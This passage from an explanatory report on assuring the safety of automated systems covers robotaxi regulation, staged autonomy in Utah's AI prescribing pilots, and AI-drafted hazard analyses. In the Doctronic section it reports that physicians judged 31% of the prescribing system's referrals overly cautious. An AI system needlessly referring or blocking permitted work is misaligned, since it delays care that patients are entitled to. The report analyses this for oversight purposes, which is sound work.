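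Ryan Conmy and colleagues propose adding claims about people to the safety case. Whoever writes the safety case should show that the team has identified every role connected with the causes of each risk, worked out what each role contributes to the risk and reduced that contribution to an acceptable level, and that no role passes an unacceptable risk to another. For Uber, training records alone could not have supported a claim that the driver would intervene. The company would also have needed to assign someone to check drivers' attention and include the results of those checks in the safety case.

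The proposal is sensible, but the missing roles were easier to find after investigators had spent more than a year explaining the crash. An analyst working before the crash would not have had their findings. Ryan Conmy and colleagues call their claims a starting point and want richer methods for finding roles in advance.

### AI-written hazard analysis

Safety engineers increasingly ask language models to draft the list of dangers on which a safety case depends, partly because this takes minutes instead of weeks. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that reviewing such a draft can make an engineer worse at finding the dangers it left out.

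The paper gives four reasons why an engineer who works from an AI's draft may miss dangers. The draft influences which kinds of danger the engineer considers. Checking its entries takes time the engineer could have spent looking for other dangers. An engineer who thinks of a danger the AI did not list may start to doubt that the danger is real. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole analysis.

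Siddique turns this into a formula. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the dangers and the AI finds 65%. The engineer then reviews the AI's draft, and each of the four effects leaves only part of the engineer's ability to find the remaining dangers: 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% respectively. The engineer's chance of finding a danger that the AI missed is

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 8.6%

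and together they find

65% + 35% × 8.6% ≈ 68%

of the dangers, compared with 85% for the engineer alone. If the engineer makes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing, the formula gives 90%.

Siddique chose the four percentages in this theoretical model as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The paper gives 88% for people and an AI who work separately and then combine their lists, but that figure is based on three people, while the 68% is based on one. With one person, the same formula gives 84%, slightly less than the engineer finds alone. Combining two lists cannot lose dangers that were on one of them, so the model must use more favorable assumptions for the engineer working alone.

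The paper also states that reviewing an AI's draft stops reducing quality once the AI finds 74% of the dangers by itself, but its own formula gives about 84%. The difference matters to managers deciding when a model is good enough to write the first draft.

Siddique cites some measurements of AI-written analysis. In one study, 64% of a language model's responses contained useful information. In another, across four models, only 19% to 37% of the generated scenarios made sense. A third found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. These studies tested earlier models, and today's would probably do better. But the studies mostly measured the quality of the draft, whereas Siddique's main concern is how the draft affects the person reading it.

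The closest evidence on how AI drafts affect hazard analysis comes from a field experiment with 758 consultants. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it performed 19 percentage points worse than those who didn't. The experiment didn't involve hazard analysis, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of safety engineers the same system with known hazards, showing only one group an AI draft, and comparing the hazards each group finds.

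For now, engineers can take the simple precaution of writing and dating their own list of dangers before opening the AI's. An assessor who receives only the final table cannot tell whether people thought through the dangers or just edited the AI's draft. Having both lists lets the assessor see how many of the dangers came from each.

### Trust that the evidence justifies

People can trust a machine too much as well as too little. The evidence that would justify their trust depends on the decision they have to make.

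A regulator decides whether to allow the system, so it needs the full safety case, including failed tests, and the power to order new tests. It also has to consider who has already approved the case, because approval is weak evidence when nearly every case receives it. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 safety cases contain a serious flaw. If developers' own reviewers approve all 80 sound cases and 18 of the flawed ones, their approval raises the chance that a case is sound only from 80% to 82%. If independent assessors approve 72 of the sound cases and four of the flawed ones, their approval raises it to 95%, but they also reject eight sound cases, which delays some useful systems.

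An assessor from another company is not necessarily independent. If the developer pays the assessor and can hire a different one next time, the assessor has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the assessor and charging the developer for the assessment.

An overall success rate of 99% does little to help staff decide when to rely on the system and when to check it. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers learn from experience when to check their current tools. However, some of the Bluebird agents' instructions puzzled the controllers who watched them. Controllers need a list of such an agent's known weaknesses, and practice with situations in which it fails, before they work beside it.

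Passengers and other road users cannot be expected to read a safety case, but they can find out whether anyone without a financial interest has examined it and whether the company publishes its results. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, up from 9% the year before, and about six in ten said they were afraid to. Their distrust can be reasonable despite Waymo's good injury record, because the question concerned self-driving vehicles in general, and good evidence about one company gives people no reason to trust all the others.

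Disclosure lets outsiders check a claim without relying on the company's interpretation, as the insurance institute did with Waymo's mileage. It also has to include bad news, which Cruise's crash report left out. Otherwise, the public would have good reason to distrust even a true account of a safe system.

### Zoox, Tesla and self-certification

American federal law does not require a regulator to approve a robotaxi's safety case before the car carries passengers. NHTSA sets standards for vehicles and their equipment, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026). NHTSA can check the certification afterwards. Some states also require their own permits.

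Many of the standards assume a human driver, which is a problem for cars built without driving controls. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, asked NHTSA to exempt its car, which has no steering wheel. NHTSA approved limited commercial use in July 2026, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026).

Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets federal safety standards, rather than asking for an exemption. It began offering rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that the agency opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. The agency wants to know how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

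NHTSA extended the deadline for Tesla's sworn answers from 30 September to 30 October. It had announced no violation by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and appears to have reached no conclusion by early December.

Tesla's approach is supported by a reasonable argument that a rule about how a brake pedal must work has little purpose in a car no passenger can drive, and NHTSA proposes to remove the brake pedal requirement for such cars. But the existing standards remain in force until the agency finishes rewriting them. If a manufacturer could make a standard inapplicable just by leaving out the part it covers, the standard would protect nobody. Asking first, as Zoox did, lets the regulator decide whether something else serves the missing part's purpose.

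Neither route tests whether the car drives well. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, wipers, lights and mirrors, so a car could meet all of them and still run red lights. NHTSA deals with dangerous driving separately, usually after someone reports it. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, opened on 9 October, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petitioner sent three video links, and the agency has to decide whether to investigate. ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) lists other investigations into Tesla's driving software, including some into crashes in fog and sun glare. Even if Tesla wins the argument over its certification, that won't show whether these complaints are true.

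### Who would judge the case

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would make safety cases compulsory for automated vehicles in the United States. The February text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), would require a manufacturer to complete a safety case for each version of its driving system and give it to the government on request. The safety case would have to explain how the system recognises the limits of its domain, reaches a minimal risk condition and responds to school buses, among other things.

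The bill would let manufacturers continue to certify themselves, without approval before release, and choose the acceptance criteria for their systems' performance. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient" are hard to enforce. A manufacturer and a regulator could read the same safety case and honestly disagree about whether the car responds "appropriately" to a cyclist.

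The February text also makes some of the most important parts optional. A manufacturer can choose whether to describe who is responsible for safety, how it checks software updates and how it monitors its cars in service. Two of the failures behind the Tempe crash, the unmonitored driver and the loss of the second driver, fall under these headings. The January draft would also have stopped states from banning a manufacturer's automated vehicles once the manufacturer had developed a safety case, even if no one outside the company had judged it.

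The bill has not become law. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February (CongressDocket). Debbie Dingell, who had sponsored it with Bob Latta, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). By June the full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement, but its leaders still hoped to include the bill in a larger transport package (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

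The BUILD America 250 Act would require safety cases for driverless lorries. It sets a clearer standard than the SELF DRIVE Act, because the manufacturer would have to show that its lorry is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May. After the November elections, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) urged Congress to abandon the bill and begin again.

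Britain plans to decide whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough before it is released. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and if nobody on board is expected to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give safety information that is false or misleading. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, but it still has to settle the safety principles it consulted on in 2026.

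The United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for many countries has been working on a common regulation for automated driving. A working party approved a draft in January 2026, with a final vote due that June. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in service. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, an official authority would judge the evidence. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, could use a parallel version.

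| Approach | Who judges safety | When |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle standards | The manufacturer, for the vehicle's equipment, with possible audits by NHTSA | Before sale, with any audit usually afterwards |
| US exemption, as for Zoox | NHTSA, for the missing equipment | Before commercial use |
| SELF DRIVE Act, if passed | The manufacturer, with NHTSA able to request the safety case | Before sale, with any review possibly afterwards |
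| British authorisation | The government | Before use |
| UN draft, in countries with prior approval | An official approval authority | Before sale |

Prior approval is better for a new kind of system because someone outside the company can challenge the safety case before the public is exposed to its mistakes. It works only if the authority has people who can find circular evidence in an argument about school buses, or notice that nobody has the job of watching the safety driver. Without them, the authority would mostly check that the document was complete.

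## Releasing in stages and watching the system in service

A regulator who accepts a safety case still has to decide how much authority the system gets at first. Increasing that authority in stages limits the harm if the safety case is wrong and produces evidence that nobody could collect before release.

### Four stages of authority

In the first stage, a human approves each action before it takes effect. In the second, actions take effect at once and a human reviews them all afterwards. In the third, humans review only a sample, and in the fourth nobody routinely reviews actions. The system has replaced the operator from the second stage onwards, because nobody can stop a bad action before it takes effect.

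Each stage needs entry criteria, a stopping rule and a rollback plan, and the developer should agree on all three with the regulator before the first stage begins. The table shows a hypothetical plan for software that prescribes medication.

| Stage | Entry criteria | Stopping rule | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approves each action | Accepted safety case, and doctors who catch at least 95% of wrong prescriptions planted among real ones | The software recommends something that could kill | Doctors prescribe without the software |
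| Human reviews afterwards | 1,000 recommendations without a dangerous error, and three months of follow-up | One serious injury, or four lesser errors in 500 prescriptions | Doctors approve every prescription again from the same day |
| Human reviews a sample | 3,000 prescriptions reviewed afterwards, with errors below the agreed limit | As in the second stage, or a sharp rise in pharmacists' queries | Doctors review everything, in advance if the danger is serious |
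| No routine review | A year of samples without a serious error, and proof that complaints and queries reveal the errors that samples found | One serious injury, or a sharp rise in complaints | Sampling resumes, or doctors approve in advance |

The number of errors that stops a stage is a compromise. Suppose the regulator can accept one lesser error per 500 prescriptions. Software with that error rate would make four or more errors in 500 prescriptions about 2% of the time, and software with five times that rate would do so about 73% of the time. Stopping at three errors would catch more bad systems but also halt more acceptable ones. But a single serious injury should stop the stage, because statistical proof would require more injuries.

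The fourth stage is hard to justify for most systems, because reviewing 1% of decisions costs little and can reveal errors that patients never notice and so never complain about. Neither of Utah's two best-known prescribing trials includes such a stage.

### Nolla's acne trial

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review for Nolla Health's acne system. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review decisions after they are made. Beyond that, they check a weekly sample.

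The state's own rules are stricter. They require two physicians in the first stage. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, before the company can apply to move on, the physicians must have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time, and the system must have missed no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". A hard stop is a rule that makes the software block a case or pass it to a doctor, for example because the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. If the state applies the "hundreds of cases" requirement literally, 100 patients are too few to complete the first stage. In the last stage, physicians must check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

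The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to report a severe injury, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. Any of these events pauses the system's authority and returns the trial to full physician review. The contract runs for 12 months from the day the service opens.

Utah may soon write the difference between these stages into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft, posted by the state on 24 November 2026, that divides clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system may act before a provider reviews its action, as long as it follows an approved protocol. Integrated autonomous systems cover diagnosis, treatment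 and prescribing without "meaningful review". In a meaningful review, a licensed provider checks the system's output for a particular patient before that patient receives it.

Under this definition, a doctor who reads last week's prescriptions is not giving meaningful review. Nolla's system would probably change class when it entered its second stage. That is a sensible legal boundary, because from then on doctors can no longer prevent a wrong prescription.

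### What error-free stages would prove

If the system made no errors in its first 100 prescriptions, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its error rate at about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 error-free prescriptions, the limit would be 0.6%. If the service then grew to 50,000 patients with one prescription each, an error rate of 0.6% would still mean 300 wrong prescriptions.

However, the entry criteria allow some errors in a stage. The system would still meet the 95% threshold if physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions. If all five were real errors, the true error rate could be as high as 10%.

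The requirement for no missed hard stops is also a weaker test than it seems. If one patient in ten should trigger a hard stop, the first 100 patients include only ten who should. A system that handled all ten correctly could still miss up to 26% of hard stops in the long run. Nolla could test this much better with several hundred invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

A total of 500 can also include too few patients from a small group to estimate the error rate for that group well. If 25 of the patients have dark skin, on which inflamed spots can look different in a photograph, the system could make no errors on those 25 and still have an error rate of 11% for patients with dark skin.

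These limits assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice 80%, the limit after 500 patients is 0.75% instead of 0.6%. They may also make the same mistakes as the system, because they judge the same photographs and answers. A photograph that makes a skin cancer look like acne could mislead both the physicians and the system.

Some harm appears only later. Acne creams often need two or three months to work, so a misdiagnosed patient may wait that long for an improvement. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic cream over months of use. Suppose the system harms one patient in 100, but only a tenth of that harm is visible within a month. Of 500 patients, five on average would eventually be harmed, but a month after the last prescription there would still be a 61% chance that no harm had become visible.

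A company with enough customers could pass 500 patients in a few weeks, so the entry criteria should include a minimum follow-up period as well as a number of patients. Someone should contact the patients at the end of that period, because those who got worse may have gone to another doctor without telling the company.

### The earlier renewals trial

The contract for Doctronic's prescription renewals has a similar structure with larger numbers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, requires a physician to review every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after it is made, and from then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

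Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase differently, reporting that the company will review 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker check. If a fault affected 1% of renewals, a full review of 1,000 would include about ten affected cases. A 10% sample would include one on average, and about 37% of such samples would include none.

The contract lists benchmarks for each phase but gives no numbers for them, so a reader cannot tell which results would have stopped the trial. One benchmark is the share of requests that the system approves, which is a poor measure of safety because a less careful system can approve more requests.

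In the state's published results from the first five months, the system recommended about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests and passed the other 280 to a doctor. The first physician agreed with 655 of the 720 recommendations, or 91%, and wanted more information about the other 65. A second physician reviewed those 65 and considered about 43 appropriate. In total, at least one physician accepted 97% of the recommendations.

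The 97% figure overstates agreement because the second physician could only raise it. If a second physician had reviewed all 720 and independently questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have accepted about 83%. Under a 95% threshold like Nolla's, Doctronic's system would pass at 97% and fail at 91%. The contract should therefore define agreement before anyone sees the results.

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. In its own analysis, the company rated the disagreements between its system and the physicians as minor to moderate risk at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still approving every renewal during this period.

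The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards. It now has a working group that meets the AI office regularly, and the state has tightened the trial. The original contract would have let the whole service advance after 250 patients. With 191 drugs on the list, that is an average of 1.3 patients per drug, and the system might never have handled some of them. Each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

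### After a software update or a move

Evidence about a system comes from one version working in one set of conditions. When either changes, the developer has to go through the evidence piece by piece and decide what still holds. For a robotaxi, the result might look like this:

| Evidence | After a software update | In a new city |
|---|---|---|
| List of the driver's duties | Stands, unless the update adds a function | Check against local laws and habits |
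| Driving exam and scenario tests | Repeat them all | Keep the results and add local situations, such as trams |
| Crash rate estimated in simulation | Repeat | Recalculate with local traffic |
| Tests of brakes and tyres | Stand, if the software uses them in the same way | Stand, unless hills or weather are harder |
| Service record | Partial evidence | Partial evidence |
| Drills with remote staff | Repeat if the car asks different questions | Repeat with local rules and emergency services |

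Even a small update to a neural network is a reason to repeat every scenario test, because retraining can change the network's response to any input, including cases unrelated to the reason for the update. In conventional software, by contrast, engineers can often show that a change to one part does not affect another.

Comparing the old and new versions directly makes the work manageable, because experts need to review only the cases where the two behave differently. Suppose the versions differ in 40 of 10,000 recorded cases, and experts find the new one better in 30 and worse in ten. The average has improved, but if one of the ten involves a child crossing the road, the developer should not release the update.

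The developer can then install the new version on 1% of the fleet before the rest, which limits the damage if the comparison missed something. The developer should also keep the old version ready to reinstall. Reinstalling it is the quickest way to undo a bad update, but it also brings back the faults that the update removed.

Updates can undermine a staged trial. Doctronic's contract, for example, describes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly updating its safety settings. If the company changed the system after the 200th patient, only 50 of the first 250 would have used the current version. An error-free record would then show only that the current version's error rate is probably below 6%, rather than the 1.2% that 250 patients would support.

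The company has also said it can "tune" the system to approve more renewals, because physicians found 31% of its referrals overly cautious. That is about 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 requests. But a less cautious setting would probably also approve some of the 193 requests per 1,000 that physicians thought it was right to refer. The office wrote in its data sheet that it would like less overcaution in the long term but was not rushing, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After any change like this, doctors should go back to approving renewals in advance until the new setting has its own record.

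Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, calls the wider problem "scope creep": after an organisation accepts a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic, for example, hopes to add injectable medicines, which it left out for safety. Adding a new type of medicine to prescribing software is like sending a robotaxi to a new city, so Utah's rule that each group of medicines must qualify separately is a good safeguard. Nolla's contract also requires written consent for changes to the approved proposal from everyone who signed it.

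The US Food and Drug Administration can review planned updates to AI medical devices in advance. Under its August 2025 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a device's maker can describe the updates it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. The agency therefore judges the tests before the maker has results to defend. The method suits small, foreseeable changes.

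Robotaxi companies have mostly repeated the stages in each new city. Waymo has usually started with specialists behind the wheel, then carried its own employees without a driver, and only then opened the service to the public. Updates have had less outside scrutiny, and the SELF DRIVE Act would do little to change that.

### Warnings before harm

Serious accidents are too rare to serve as the main warning that a system has become worse. If a fleet has one injury crash and 100 near misses a month, an increase to two crashes could easily be chance, but an increase to 200 near misses could not. Regulators therefore watch more frequent events, although each type can be misleading.

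A near miss is an event that almost caused harm, such as a car stopping 20 centimetres short of a cyclist, or a pharmacist querying a dose. Developers usually find near misses in the system's own records. If a car never detects the cyclist, it records no near miss, so the worst failures may be missing from the count. Pharmacists may also query fewer prescriptions as they come to trust the software. The number of near misses per accident can change. An update that makes a car brake earlier for vehicles would reduce near misses without making it better at seeing pedestrians.

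Outsiders can count rule breaches more easily, but the count depends on who is looking for them, as with Austin's camera-equipped school buses. Some breaches are harmless or even sensible, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. A car can also obey every rule and still drive too fast for the conditions.

When a system asks for help less often, it may have become more skilful or just less cautious. Doctronic's results allow a rough check. The system referred 280 of every 1,000 cases to a doctor, and physicians considered 193 of those referrals appropriate. If patients' needs stay the same and referrals fall to 200, the system may have become more skilful. If they fall to 150, it must be deciding at least 43 cases that a doctor should have seen. Even at 200, it may have dropped the wrong referrals, so a physician should review a sample of the cases that the old version would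 have referred but the new one did not.

Utah tells companies to treat a referral as the tool working correctly, and says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by making fewer referrals. This removes a bad incentive from the contract, but companies still have to pay for the doctors' time that referrals take.

A referral is also useful only if someone answers it in time. Another company, Legion Health, is testing renewals of psychiatric medicines in Utah. Its system must refer any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or worsening symptoms. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, urgent cases should reach a provider's queue within "24 business hours", which could be three working days if each is eight hours long. A suicidal patient needs help faster than that, and a count of referrals wouldn't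 show whether anyone had read the queue.

The last signal is a departure from the operating domain, such as a robotaxi driving in heavier rain than its approval allows or an acne system treating a 16-year-old. A count of zero could mean that the system always stays inside its domain or that it fails to detect when it leaves. The developer can find out which by comparing the system's records with independent ones, such as rainfall data from weather stations or patients' dates of birth from pharmacy records. A rising count may mean only that the weather has been bad, so engineers should also check how the system behaved during each departure.

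These signals are most useful together. If requests for help fall while near misses and pharmacists' queries stay level in an independent check, greater skill is the more likely explanation. If requests fall but queries rise, the developer should return to the previous stage without waiting for an injury.

### People who can still do the job

Returning to an earlier stage of a staged plan requires people who can take over the work again, and a company may no longer employ enough of them. Suppose a prescribing service issues 3,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 10% of them, at five minutes each, for a total of 25 hours. If a serious injury returns the service to full review, the checks take 250 hours a month with one physician per prescription and 500 with two. A company that can find only 100 physician hours a month has to turn most of its patients away, so it should plan in advance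 where they will go.

The people who remain may also have become worse at the job. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish medical centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they later did without it.

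The 95% interval for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study compared two periods, and the doctors' workload or patients may have changed between them, so the evidence is suggestive. It is worrying because these doctors still performed every examination themselves, with the software only giving advice, and people whose jobs a machine has taken over entirely get much less practice.

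An organisation can keep its staff skilled by leaving some of the work to them. For example, a clinic could send 5% of renewal requests to doctors who decide without seeing the software's recommendation. This uses up some of the time the software was meant to save, but it also gives the clinic new human decisions each month to compare with the software's. Air traffic controllers could practise in a simulator, where instructors can measure whether they still keep aircraft safely apart. If their results fall below the standard for a licence, the system can no longer rely on them as a fallback and should not gain more authority.

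A city with 1,000 robotaxis cannot simply return to human drivers, because it does not have 1,000 of them on standby. The practical fallback is to run fewer robotaxis or limit them to fewer streets. This is easier while buses and ordinary taxis can still carry the passengers, so a city should think about these alternatives before they go out of business.

### When a correction fails

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company installed a fix. When a fault returns like this, either the engineers misunderstood its cause or their test did not reflect real road conditions. They can find out which by recreating the new failure in the test they used to approve the fix. If the software passes the test, the test is defective, and its other results are less trustworthy too.

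The developer should reduce the system's authority before starting on a second fix, so that the public isn't exposed to the same risk while engineers try again. The reduction can be narrow, such as keeping cars away from school bus routes when children are travelling.

The second fix also needs a longer trial than people tend to expect. Suppose a car used to pass a stopped school bus illegally once in 1,000 encounters. If the fix did nothing, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 encounters. It takes about 3,000 encounters to reduce that chance to 5%. Miles driven during school holidays do not count towards this total, because the school buses are not running.

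If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation in its contract with Utah, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan for solving the problem. If the company cannot produce an adequate plan, the agreement ends and the state can enforce its normal rules again. This procedure sets no deadline for the plan and doesn't automatically return the system to an earlier stage in the meantime, although the office can end the agreement at any time. Adding a deadline and an automatic return to an earlier stage would make the procedure safer.

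Ending a service can also hurt people. A patient with two days of heart medicine left may have no doctor ready to renew the prescription. The company should keep an up-to-date list of patients who will soon run out, and have doctors ready to see them before it switches the software off.
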